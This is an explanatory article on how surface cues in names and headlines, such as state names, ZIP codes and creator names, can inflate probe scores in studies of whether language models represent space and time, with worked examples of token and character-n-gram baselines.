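# Surface-form and explicit-marker leakage in datasets that probe language models for space and time

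## What do probes for space and time measure, and what is a surface cue?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its training data is only text, much of it about places, people and events, with no maps or calendars. Since 2023, several researchers have looked inside such networks to find out whether they form something like a map or a timeline. They usually use a probe, a very simple statistical model that takes the numbers inside the network while it processes a name, such as "Los Angeles", and predicts latitude and longitude from them. If the probe does well on names not used to fit it, those numbers must contain information about location.

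What a probe's success shows depends on the names in the dataset. Many English place names end in "ham", a headline can contain the year it was printed, and an entry such as "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. A probe may therefore succeed because the network has learned where a place lies or because the letters of the name narrow down the answer, and its accuracy can be the same in both cases.

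### From a name to a prediction

Before a text reaches the network, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains through small worked examples. The method starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc", where the most common pair is "dc". After tens of thousands of merges, frequent words are single tokens and rarer ones remain in pieces.

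A token need not mean anything by itself. Llama-2, a family of openly available models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the odder ways it splits words. "Calgary" becomes "Cal", "g" and "ary"; "Hawaii" becomes "Hawai" and "i"; and "northeastern" becomes four tokens, none of which is "north" or "east". The tokenizer, which Llama-2 inherited from the first LLaMA models, splits numbers into single digits, so the model receives "2016" in a headline as four separate digits. *Skywork* (2023) describes a Chinese-English model that adopted the same practice.

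The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters). At each layer, each token has a vector called its activation, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in that model. Researchers who probe names nearly always use the activation at the name's last token, because information in these models flows only from left to right. The vector at "Cal" in "Calgary", for example, cannot contain anything about the "gary" that follows. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. After "Space", the text could equally continue as "Space Jam", so the network can bring in what it has stored about the tower only at the end of the name.

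Researchers understand fairly well how a model combines the pieces, at least for ordinary words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split common English words and traced how Llama-2-7B processed the fragments. In one of its earliest layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the next processing step combines this signal with the last piece's own vector. Names used in probing usually have more than one token. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of the names he ran through the tokenizer of another model family, Pythia, had more than one token, with a median of three. A telling word anywhere in a name can therefore affect the activation at the last token, so an earlier "Iowa" can still influence the activation read at "County".

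The probe itself is usually a ridge regression. Stack the activations of n names into a matrix A, one row per name, and put their labels (a latitude and a longitude, or a year) into a matrix Y with the same number of rows. The probe is a matrix of weights W, and ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the squared error of the predictions AW. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and the number λ sets how severely. The solution has a closed form, with I the identity matrix:

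Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

In practice, the probe also adds a constant to each prediction, which is equivalent to subtracting the means from A and Y before fitting.

The penalty matters because a probe with 4,096 weights per label can easily fit chance correlations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that, along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight equals the covariance with the label divided by the sum of the variance and λ/n. When λ is zero, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a chance correlation. A positive λ limits that weight because the divisor can't fall below λ/n.

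To score a probe, researchers apply it to names they kept out of the fitting and compute

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true label, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean label. R² is the share of the labels' variance that the probe explains. As Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, spells out, perfect predictions score one, always guessing the mean scores zero, and anything worse than the mean comes out negative.

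### The study that set the pattern

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), presented in 2024 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, combined these pieces on a larger scale than anyone had tried before, and most later work starts from its data or method. The paper uses six datasets with nearly 187,000 entries in total. Three contain places, labelled with coordinates. The other three contain historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, labelled with year of death; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, labelled with release date; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, labelled with publication date.

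Gurnee and Tegmark ran every entry through three sizes of Llama-2 and six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They stored the last token's activation at each layer and fitted a ridge probe to each layer's activations, choosing the regularization strength λ by cross-validation on the training data. The scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each network.

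| Dataset | Entries | Example | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Blanche of Castile | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | 0.564 | 0.746 |

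Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Pythia scored well below Llama-2, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its smaller training set (300 billion tokens against 2 trillion). Nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, did hardly better than linear ones. Scores were lowest for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, since few people outside the city have heard of most of the places on the list.

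The published figures are reproducible. Barenholtz reran the Llama-2-7B probes on world places and historical figures and came within 0.01 of the published values, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, obtained 0.218 for New York where the original has 0.219. But the probes' errors can be large in years or kilometres. In Barenholtz's rerun, an R² of 0.78 for the year of death went with a median error of 95 years. On a subset of the world places, an R² of about 0.9 went with a median error of 758 kilometres. Predictions can miss by this much and still explain most of the variance because the labels span the whole globe or three millennia.

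Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or a more coherent picture of the world, and concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". Sebastian Ruder was not surprised. In the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, he pointed to a decade of work that had already recovered geographic information from far simpler word vectors, and wished that studies of large models would draw baselines from it.

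A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged. Emneby and colleagues predicted birth years from the last token of people's names in Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, with an error of 0.07, against 0.25 for a ridge probe, on a scale where guessing the mean scores 1. They then copied the value along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's. If the network relied on that direction, its guess at the second person's decade of birth should have moved towards the first person's. Copying the value along the unpenalised probe's direction did no better than leaving the network alone, while using the ridge probe, whose penalty they had tuned for this effect, roughly halved the error.

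All the scores in the table date from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, but the method is still in use. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Decoupes and Guille used it to compare models too small to answer a direct question about coordinates reliably. They fitted ridge probes to the final token of French city names in 29 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, training on 100 cities and testing on 900.

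### Clues in the string

The surface form of an entry is its string of characters and tokens, considered apart from what the string names. Some strings contain an explicit marker, which gives or nearly gives the answer, such as a year, a ZIP code or the name of a state. Other cues are weaker, such as a typically Welsh double "l" or a word that came into fashion in a particular decade. Surface-cue leakage is the presence of such cues in the input, which lets a predictor find the label, at least approximately, without any knowledge of the place, person or event.

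In machine learning, "leakage" more often refers to overlap between training and test items than to surface cues. Gurnee and Tegmark guarded against overlap by keeping all the New York locations in one complex, such as LaGuardia airport, on the same side of the split, and they did the same with all the works of one artist or author. Otherwise a probe could learn the date of one Queen song and reuse it for another. But if a school has "Brooklyn" in its name, a probe can still learn from unrelated training entries what "Brooklyn" implies about latitude and longitude, even when no other building on the school's site appears in the training data. Dealing with surface cues like this requires changing the strings or measuring how well the strings alone predict place and date.

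### From the string to the map

A probe can pick up information at any of four levels, each requiring more of the network than the one before: the string alone, word associations, knowledge of the particular entity, and an ordered map or timeline. The middle two levels follow Barenholtz, who compared vectors for the words in a name, vectors for the entity it refers to, and the activations of language models.

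A predictor given only the string "Calgary" can learn where places with similarly spelled names tend to lie. That helps little here and may even mislead, because the name is Scottish Gaelic and the Canadian city took it from a hamlet on the Isle of Mull. Word associations work better. "Calgary" often appears in print near Alberta, oil, hockey and the Stampede, and a static word vector (a fixed list of numbers for each word, learned from the words around it) captures those associations. Other words that appear in similar contexts belong to western Canada, so a probe can predict the right region without using any coordinates or facts about the city. Knowledge of the entity means distinguishing the city at 51° north and 114° west from the hamlet, which shares its name and hence its word vector. An ordered map would also place Calgary south of Edmonton and east of Vancouver, at distances consistent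 with each other, and should let a probe predict sensible positions for Canadian cities even if its training data included no Canadian cities.

The same levels apply to the headline about the pilgrims. In a collection that stops at 2020, "Socially Distanced" nearly identifies the year, and a predictor that assigns a fixed score to each token could learn this from other pandemic headlines without any information about the hajj. Word associations could link the phrase to lockdowns and masks, and so to 2020, even if it appeared in no training headline, but only if the vectors came from recent enough text. GloVe, a widely used set published in 2014, predates the pandemic. Knowledge of the event means knowing about that summer's pilgrimage, which Saudi Arabia limited to a small number of residents and which began at the end of July. A timeline would place it after the 2019 hajj and before the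 American election in November 2020.

A high probe score does not by itself show that a network encodes places' coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that if the network merely marks which country a place belongs to, the probe can learn a latitude for each country from its training labels and supply the geography itself. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and always answers with that country's average position. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe in the table, even though it assigns Calgary and Halifax the same position.

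The most basic question is what a probe has shown if a predictor that sees only the string does nearly as well. The network also receives only the string, but Llama-2 had already been trained on two trillion tokens, whereas a surface baseline can learn only from the labelled names in the probe's training set. Garg calls the baseline's score a floor and treats the rest of the probe's score as what the network adds, through earlier training or through computation. With runs of two to four adjacent characters as the only input, his floors range from 0.16 for artworks to 0.61 for world places. These are low estimates, because a better predictor might extract more information from the same strings.

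A near tie between the probe and the baseline removes the reason to prefer the richer explanation, but it would not prove that the network lacks the information. The baseline may be relying on the word "Brooklyn" in a school's name while the network has real information about the school, and a single R² for the whole test set cannot reveal this. Names whose spelling suggests the wrong place are more useful here. A predictor that has learned to recognise Scottish Gaelic would place Calgary in Scotland, so a probe that places it in Alberta must be using information other than the spelling.

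## Which clues to place and date do the probing datasets contain?

Many places share a name, as the two Calgarys do, and so do many songs. Each string in a probing dataset needs to refer to only one thing, so the builder must either drop ambiguous names or add something to them, such as a state, a country or an author. Most explicit markers in these datasets are additions of this kind. Other clues were already in the names, or come from the choice of which names to include.

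Gurnee and Tegmark describe in an appendix where their six datasets come from, what they filtered out and which weaknesses they noticed. In their simplest set-up, the network receives only a beginning-of-text marker and the entry. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude in the prompt, or mentioning that it was in the US or in New York, hardly changed the scores.

### World places

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark queried it for populated places, natural places and structures such as buildings, and matched the results to Wikipedia articles. They dropped every place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, because a language model is less likely to know places that few people look up. This threshold is low, at under five views a day. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* reused the dataset with a newer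 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that the model could not name the right country for about 7,000 of the 40,000 places. For places like these, a probe may have little information beyond what the name suggests.

About a quarter of the names, nearly 10,000, ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, giving "Iowa's Dallas County". They needed the state to identify the county, but did not want to probe a token that was a common state or country name.

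The change matters because the probe reads the last token's vector. In "Dallas County, Iowa", that token belongs to "Iowa", so its vector identifies the state even before the first layer. A probe could learn one location for each state name. In "Iowa's Dallas County", the last token belongs to "County", and its initial vector is the same for every county in the dataset. Attention still carries "Iowa" to that token, so the rearrangement blocks the crudest shortcut but leaves the clue available. Without the word "Iowa", no model could tell which Dallas County was meant, since Alabama, Arkansas, Missouri and Texas have one too.

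Later researchers may not have used the rearranged names. Barenholtz describes the released place names as Wikipedia titles and matched 89% of them by name to entries in a set of Wikipedia-based vectors, which would be unlikely if a quarter of them started with "Iowa's" or similar. Perhaps the released file has the original order, and Gurnee and Tegmark's code rearranges the names when it prepares the input. If so, and if Barenholtz ran the names as they appear in the file, many of his activations came from the state name itself. His score nearly matched Gurnee and Tegmark's, so the position of the state would have made almost no difference to the overall score.

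Words for kinds of place often come last in a name, where the probe reads. "County" is a clue to location because many of the counties with articles on English Wikipedia are American. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed a similar problem with railway stations. Their data contain many more from the United Kingdom than from any other country, though they do not say how many. Most British stations have English Wikipedia titles ending in "railway station", so a probe can learn to shift its prediction towards Britain for any name with that ending.

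Such words probably explain only a small part of the score. Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of place at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. For each entry, they measured the share of entries whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.120 to 0.151 when the tested type was left out of training. A probe trained without stations can't have learned where stations tend to be, and it still did far better than chance.

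English Wikipedia also skews the data towards English-speaking countries. Barenholtz's counts by continent cover the names with at least one word in GloVe's vocabulary, about 85% of the total. Oceania has 3,526 of these names (11%) but less than 1% of the world's people. Asia, with nearly 60% of the world's people, has 7,104 (22%), though the names missing from GloVe may well be disproportionately Asian. A large share of the names are therefore English, and an English spelling alone does not distinguish Britain from North America or Australia.

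*More than Correlation* (2023), a study of whether language models learn causal representations of space, took a list of world cities and added each city's administrative district to its name, because some cities had the same name. It then averaged the activations of all the tokens, so the probed vector included the district's tokens. The prompt was meant to draw spatial information "exclusively from city names", but a probe could get much of it from the districts. The study also used the original-language spelling rather than plain ASCII, so the names kept accents and letters typical of particular languages.

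### US places

For the US places, Gurnee and Tegmark took the American structures and natural places from the world dataset and added colleges from DBpedia. Counties, cities and ZIP codes came from a census data aggregator. They included only the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC, and dropped cities with fewer than 500 people.

Here they deleted most places that share a name. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, for example. They kept a city or county with a shared name only if it had at least twice the population of the next largest, which keeps Portland, Oregon, and removes Portland, Maine. The remaining names, such as "Riverside County", need no state marker. But the deletion also removes places whose names suggest somewhere better known, which could have helped to distinguish a model's use of spelling from its knowledge of places. Without a state in the string, though,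 no model could be expected to know that "Portland" meant the one in Maine.

State names remain in the strings where they are part of a proper name, as in Ohio State University. Some entries taken from the world dataset may also still begin with a state name. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report how many entries of either kind there are.

ZIP codes are the most explicit markers in any of the six datasets. The first of the five digits stands for a group of states, and the groups run roughly from east to west:

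- 0 covers New England and New Jersey, and 1 covers New York, Pennsylvania and Delaware.
- 2 and 3 continue down the Atlantic coast to Florida and take in Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee.
- 4 to 7 cover the middle of the country, from Michigan to Texas.
- 8 covers the Mountain West, apart from Montana, and 9 the Pacific coast.

The order isn't perfect, since Montana's codes start with 5 although it lies well to the west of Illinois, whose codes start with 6. But the next two digits narrow the area to that around a regional sorting centre, so the first three often confine a place to part of a state. Fenway Park's 02215 is in Boston and 90210 is in Beverly Hills. A predictor given a new ZIP code could get close to the right coordinates by finding the nearest numbers in its training data, without any information about the neighbourhood.

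Llama-2 receives a ZIP code one digit at a time, and the probe reads the activation at the last digit, which is the least informative about the region. Attention has to bring in the earlier digits, as with "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark don't say how many of the 29,997 entries are ZIP codes, or whether they added a label or a city to the bare numbers, which would have been a further clue. They applied a population filter, with a main threshold of 10,000 people, but don't describe any control for the location information in the digits. The US score therefore combines entries like "Fenway Park", which require stored knowledge about the place, with an unknown number of ZIP codes that the network could locate by arithmetic on the digits.

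### New York City

The New York entries come from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, places of worship, transport facilities, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark removed many entries that described the positions of buoys in the city's waterways.

Many of the remaining names refer to something nearby. "Borden Avenue Bridge" includes the name of a street in Queens, and the name of a school or housing estate may include its borough or neighbourhood. Numbered streets are more informative, because Manhattan's street numbers rise towards the north and so indicate latitude. The clue is less reliable across the city, since Brooklyn and Queens also have numbered streets, and both Manhattan and Brooklyn have an 86th Street.

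The split keeps each complex entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but it can separate two buildings on the same street, because they usually belong to different complexes.

Gurnee and Tegmark don't report how many entries contain a street or borough. However many do, the probe gained little from these clues, because its New York scores are low even though they also reflect all the information the networks store about the places.

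### Historical figures

The historical figures come from a dataset of 1.22 million notable people that Annamoradnejad and Annamoradnejad published in 2022. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They measured fame by each person's identifier number in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and call this measure imperfect. They say the deaths range from 1000 BC to AD 2000, while Barenholtz found death years from 935 BC to AD 2021 in the released file.

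The cap affects which clues the names contain, because without it people from the last two centuries would dominate. With the cap, 14,195 of the 36,584 names in Barenholtz's GloVe-covered set (39%) belong to people who died by 1385, when many Europeans still had no hereditary surname. Chroniclers and later historians told such people apart by place, rank or number. "Blanche of Castile", one of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples, has a form typical of medieval nobility, and Castile was a separate kingdom only from the eleventh century to about the sixteenth. Regnal numbers also help date a name, since Louis XIV of France must have lived after Louis IX, but a number means little without the kingdom. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz counts how many names contain a number or a place.

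Gurnee and Tegmark's result does not depend on occupations, since Barenholtz ran the names alone and got almost the same score. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the dataset as containing names and occupations, so the network's input may also have included words like "queen" or "astronomer". An occupation could be a strong clue, since astronauts, for example, died in the twentieth century or later. But their examples are bare names, such as "Cleopatra" and "Carl Sagan", and the simplest prompt contains only the name.

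The description of this dataset mentions no safeguard against clues in the names. There is also no rule for keeping relatives or members of one dynasty in the same split, although there is one for buildings in New York. One Castilian princess can therefore be in the training data and her sister in the test data.

### Songs, films and books

The artworks, most of them songs, come from DBpedia and had to pass the same page-view threshold as the world places. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so Gurnee and Tegmark put the creator's name in front, as in "Stephen King's It" and "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".

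Every entry includes the creator's name, which is a strong clue to the date. The dataset runs from 1950 to 2020, and Stephen King published his first novel in 1974, so his name rules out the first third of the period. Even when the data is split by creator, a network trained on text about King will associate him with the right decades, and a probe trained on other authors can use that association. The probe can get fairly close to 1986, when *It* was published, even if the activation contains nothing about the book.

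The type of work is another clue to its date, because songs, films and books are not spread evenly over the seven decades. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type out of training, the error rose from 0.224 to 0.305 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.159 to 0.271 for Llama-2-70B. These rises were larger than when they left out a type of world place. The probes still ranked the works of the missing type well, which suggests that they dated the whole type too early or too late. Titles can also contain years, but these may mislead, as with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out in 1968.

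### Headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark took *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 from a collection covering thirty years. To get headlines about events with a definite date, they used only the first ten pages of the print edition and only the foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituary desks, and removed every headline with a question mark.

These filters probably make date clues more common. A front-section headline is more likely than a recipe or a film review to name a president, a war or a hurricane. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report removing years, months or names, or say how many headlines contain a written year. Headlines without digits can also contain date clues, like the one about "Socially Distanced" pilgrims. How well such wording predicts dates is discussed later.

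They describe no rule for keeping headlines about the same story together either. If two headlines about a storm appeared a day apart, one may be in the training data and the other in the test data, and the probe can learn the storm's date from the training headline. They avoided this problem with Queen's songs. It may not matter much, though, since leaving a whole year out of training raised the error only from 0.258 to 0.264 for Llama-2-7B.

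A clue near the start of a headline is far from the token the probe reads. When Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop to each headline and probed the full stop instead, the score improved noticeably. They suggest that the network stores a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and that summary could include the clue.

### Cities with their countries, and presidents' speeches

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for place and date in embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which represent each text as a single vector. They found a direction for each scale without training a probe, by choosing a few pairs of texts from opposite ends, such as early and late speeches, and subtracting one group's vectors from the other's. They then ranked all the texts by how closely their vectors aligned with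 that direction. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

In one test, Feuerstein and colleagues used the best-known cities in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, those with more than 2.5 million page views. They added the country to each name, as in "Manhattan, United States", and ranked the cities by longitude along three stretches of the globe. The τ values were 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They take the last figure as a hint that the model represents longitude as a circle.

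But much of the order can be recovered from the country names alone. "Australia" and "New Zealand" belong at one end of the Pacific stretch and "United States" and "Mexico" at the other, so a ranking that separated only these two groups would order every pair across the ocean correctly. It could not place Los Angeles west of Chicago, so the city names may have contributed too. A run without the country names would show how much, but Feuerstein and colleagues report none for these cities.

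They did use bare names for another set, of famous landmarks and World Heritage sites, and obtained 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. Some of these names contain a location, like the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which they added as an extreme point. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York. They suggest that its many replicas or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" might be responsible.

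For dates, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, shortened only where a speech exceeded the model's limit. An address of several thousand words can contain many years, names and laws. It also has the style of one president, and each president in this period served for a single unbroken stretch. With one speech a year, a model that put the six presidents in the right order but shuffled each one's speeches at random would have an average τ of about 0.81. Feuerstein and colleagues report 0.79 for the better of two models, with three pairs of speeches defining the direction, so their result doesn't require any sense of time within a presidency.

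Feuerstein and colleagues also ranked each party's speeches separately, and there the model did better than the shuffled ranking would. It scored 0.87 for Republican presidents, against about 0.69 for shuffling, and 0.71 for Democrats, against about 0.53. Some of this advantage may come from the method. Six of each party's roughly sixteen speeches form the three pairs that define the direction, so those six tend to end up in the right order. They state that they left such texts out of the score for a third dataset, of newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, but not for the speeches.

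The newspaper articles contain their own clues because each day's vector averages all the titles and subtitles in one paper's world section. A direction defined by one period did not extend reliably to earlier or later dates, and Feuerstein and colleagues attribute the signal to "semantic and thematic drift" rather than to a universal time axis. They report that a signal remained in preliminary tests after they masked years, events and people's names, but they give no figures.

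The table lists the main clues in each dataset and what the researchers did about them.

| Dataset | Main clues in the string | Entries affected | Safeguard described |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | State or province; words such as "railway station" | About 25% have a state or province; no count for the rest | Moved the state or province away from the last token |
| US places | ZIP code digits; states in proper names | No count | None for these clues |
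| New York City places | Streets, boroughs, institutions | No count | Kept each complex on one side of the split |
| Historical figures | Regnal numbers; forms such as "of Castile" | No count | None |
| Artworks | Creator's name | All | Kept each creator on one side of the split |
| Headlines | Written years; people and events in the news | No count | None for wording |
| Cities in *More than Correlation* | Administrative district | All | None |
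| Cities in Feuerstein and colleagues | Country | All | None |
| Speeches in Feuerstein and colleagues | Years, names, each president's style | No count | Ranked each party separately; preliminary masking tests |

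## How are predictors built from tokens and spelling alone?

A surface baseline directly measures how much the clues in a dataset help a probe. It can use whole tokens or the letters inside them. Counting the clues would not show this, because some reveal more than others. A name ending in "County" can belong to a place anywhere from Maine to California, whereas a written year may give the date itself.

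### Scores for tokens

The simplest baseline gives each token a fixed score and adds the scores up. For latitude, the recipe is as follows:

1. Split every name with the network's own tokenizer, so that the baseline and the network receive the same pieces.
2. Make one column for each distinct token in the training names, and enter in each name's row how often each token occurs. The row for "Calgary" has a 1 under "Cal", "g" and "ary" and zeros elsewhere.
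3. Fit a ridge regression with an intercept from these rows to the latitudes, choosing the penalty λ by cross-validation on the training names.
4. For a new name, add its tokens' scores to the intercept. A token that never occurred in training contributes nothing.

Statisticians call the columns one-hot features because each token switches on a single column. The resulting bag-of-tokens predictor ignores token order. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so changing "2010" to "2001" in a headline doesn't change the prediction. The predictor also gives "New" the same longitude score in New York, New Delhi and New Zealand.

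Adding a column for each pair of adjacent tokens eases both problems. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with baselines that receive only a question's text. One baseline uses single words and adjacent pairs that occur in at least two questions. Another uses hand-made features, such as whether the question contains a year, the year's value, and the number of digits and capitalised words. For headlines, a column with the year's value would let a baseline use "2016" even if no training headline contained it.

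Since probes usually read the activation at the last token, it is also worth knowing how far that token goes alone. A last-token lookup predicts, for each new name, the average label of the training names with the same last token. An average over one or two names is unreliable, so the lookup should pull it towards the general level. Ridge regression with one column per last token does this automatically. If nₜ training names end in token t and their mean label is ȳₜ, the token's score is

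sₜ = nₜ / (nₜ + λ) × (ȳₜ − b)

where b is the intercept. With λ = 1, a token that occurs once keeps half of its deviation from b, and one that occurs 99 times keeps 99%. Running the lookup on the world dataset twice, with "Dallas County, Iowa" and then with "Iowa's Dallas County", would measure how much of a shortcut Gurnee and Tegmark closed by moving the state.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data consists of two French and two English places, and the only features are the endings "ac" and "ham".

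| Place | Ends in "ac" | Ends in "ham" | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognac | 1 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Aurillac | 1 | 0 | 44.9 |
| Birmingham | 0 | 1 | 52.5 |
| Nottingham | 0 | 1 | 53.0 |

The mean latitude is 49.03. Subtracting the means turns every 1 in the table into ½ and every 0 into −½, and leaves latitudes of −3.33, −4.13, 3.48 and 3.98. With λ = 1, the two parts of the ridge formula are

AᵀA + λI = [2, −1; −1, 2] and AᵀY = [−7.45; 7.45]

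and solving for the weights gives −2.48 for "ac" and +2.48 for "ham". Because every name here has exactly one of the two endings, the lookup formula gives the same result. The French pair averages 45.3, which is 3.73 below the intercept, and two thirds of that is 2.48.

For Bergerac, another town in south-western France, the prediction is 49.03 − 2.48, or 46.5. The true latitude is 44.9, so the error is about 180 kilometres. Most of this error comes from the penalty, since the plain average of the two French towns would have missed by only 0.4 degrees. For Birmingham in Alabama, the prediction is 51.5 and the true latitude is 33.5, an error of about 2,000 kilometres. The predictor gives 49.0 for any name with neither ending.

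If the string also contained "Alabama", and other Alabama names occurred in training, a bag-of-tokens predictor could correct much of the second error. With the endings alone, it gives both Birminghams the same prediction, whatever its weights.

### Scores for spelling

In practice nobody knows in advance which endings matter, so the usual baseline takes every short run of characters, or character n-gram, and lets the regression sort them out:

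1. Mark where the name begins and ends. *What's in a Name?* (2021), which describes a classifier that guesses gender from names, writes Anna as "\_anna\_". With such marks, the final "ham\_" of Nottingham differs from the initial "\_ham" of Hampstead.
2. Count every run of two to four characters, the range that Garg used. "\_calgary\_" contains 21 of them.
3. Multiply each count by ln(N/d), where N is the number of training names and d the number that contain the run. Among 30,000 names, a run that occurs in 30 gets a factor of 6.9, and one that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. This weighting is known as TF-IDF, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency".
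4. Scale each row to the same length, so that long names don't have larger numbers overall, and fit a ridge regression as before.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four text-only classifiers for detecting harmful requests. Each used a different input: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, runs of three to five characters inside words, or the length of the request. The classifier that used character runs did best.

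Character runs preserve some order, which helps with numbers. The run "\_022" contains the first three digits of a Boston ZIP code, and "2016" is itself a run. Runs also let the baseline use part of a word that was absent from its training data, as with Bergerac. But the individual weights are hard to interpret because the runs overlap, which spreads the effect of a string across several weights. In the gender classifier, the weight for "anna\_" pointed towards "male", even though names with that ending are typically female.

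### From spelling to language to place

A baseline can also guess the language or nationality of a name first and derive the location or date from the guess. This needs a separate list of names with known nationalities. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) drew such a list from name2nat, a collection of 890,248 romanised personal names. Inoshita kept the 99 nationalities with at least 500 names and took at most 800 names from each, which left 75,345 names. One of the classifiers is a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. Its input is the TF-IDF weights of up to 50,000 character runs, each one to four characters long. Inoshita used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, to convert its raw scores to probabilities.

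A ridge regression then goes from the probabilities to the labels. If pₖ is the probability of nationality k, the prediction is

ŷ = b + Σ θₖpₖ

where the regression learns a latitude or year score θₖ for each nationality from the probe's training names. Suppose b is zero and the learned latitudes are 46 for French and 53 for English. A name that comes out as 70% French and 30% English then gets a latitude of 48.1.

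This baseline predicts only from the guessed nationality, so it isolates the information in a name's language and discards most other clues, such as "railway station" or a regnal number. It will therefore usually be weaker than a direct regression on the character runs, but its errors are easier to explain.

In *What's in a name?*, Konstantopoulos (2007) trained a classifier to identify the language of footballers' names. Its average F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 27% to 60% when it learned from names rather than running text. A baseline for places should therefore learn from place names. Konstantopoulos also removed all accents, because a letter such as "ř" can identify Czech by itself, but a baseline for a probe should keep them if the network's input has them.

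A researcher should first remove anyone on the separate list who is also in the probe's test set. A large language model should not do the guessing, because a surface baseline is supposed to exclude world knowledge. Inoshita found that GPT-4.1-mini beat the spelling classifiers by a wide margin and attributes this to such knowledge.

### Averaged embeddings are a bag of tokens

Probes on the network's input embeddings are closely related to the token baselines. Before the first layer, the activation of each token is that token's row in the input embedding matrix E, which has about 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The network has not yet combined the tokens, so a token has the same row in every name that contains it. Barenholtz fitted probes to the last token's row and to the average of the rows for all the tokens in a name. A probe on the last token's row is a form of last-token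 lookup, and a probe on the average is a bag-of-tokens predictor.

To see this, let c be the vector of a name's token counts and n the number of its tokens. The average of its embeddings is Eᵀc/n. A linear probe with weights w and intercept b predicts

ŷ = w·(Eᵀc/n) + b = (Ew)·c/n + b

The vector Ew gives each token a fixed score, whatever name it appears in, and the prediction is b plus the average score of the name's tokens. If the scores of "Cal", "g" and "ary" were 12, 0 and −3, the prediction for "Calgary" would be b + 3, and reordering the three tokens would not change it.

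FastText classifies text by averaging word vectors and applying a linear layer. In *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved that, however long those vectors are, an equivalent classifier exists whose vectors have only as many numbers as there are classes. Similarly, a probe for latitude and longitude reduces each token's 4,096 numbers to two.

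Dividing by n, the number of tokens, reduces each token's influence in long strings. In a fifteen-token headline, an informative token contributes only a fifteenth of its score, while a one-hot regression on plain counts would use the whole score.

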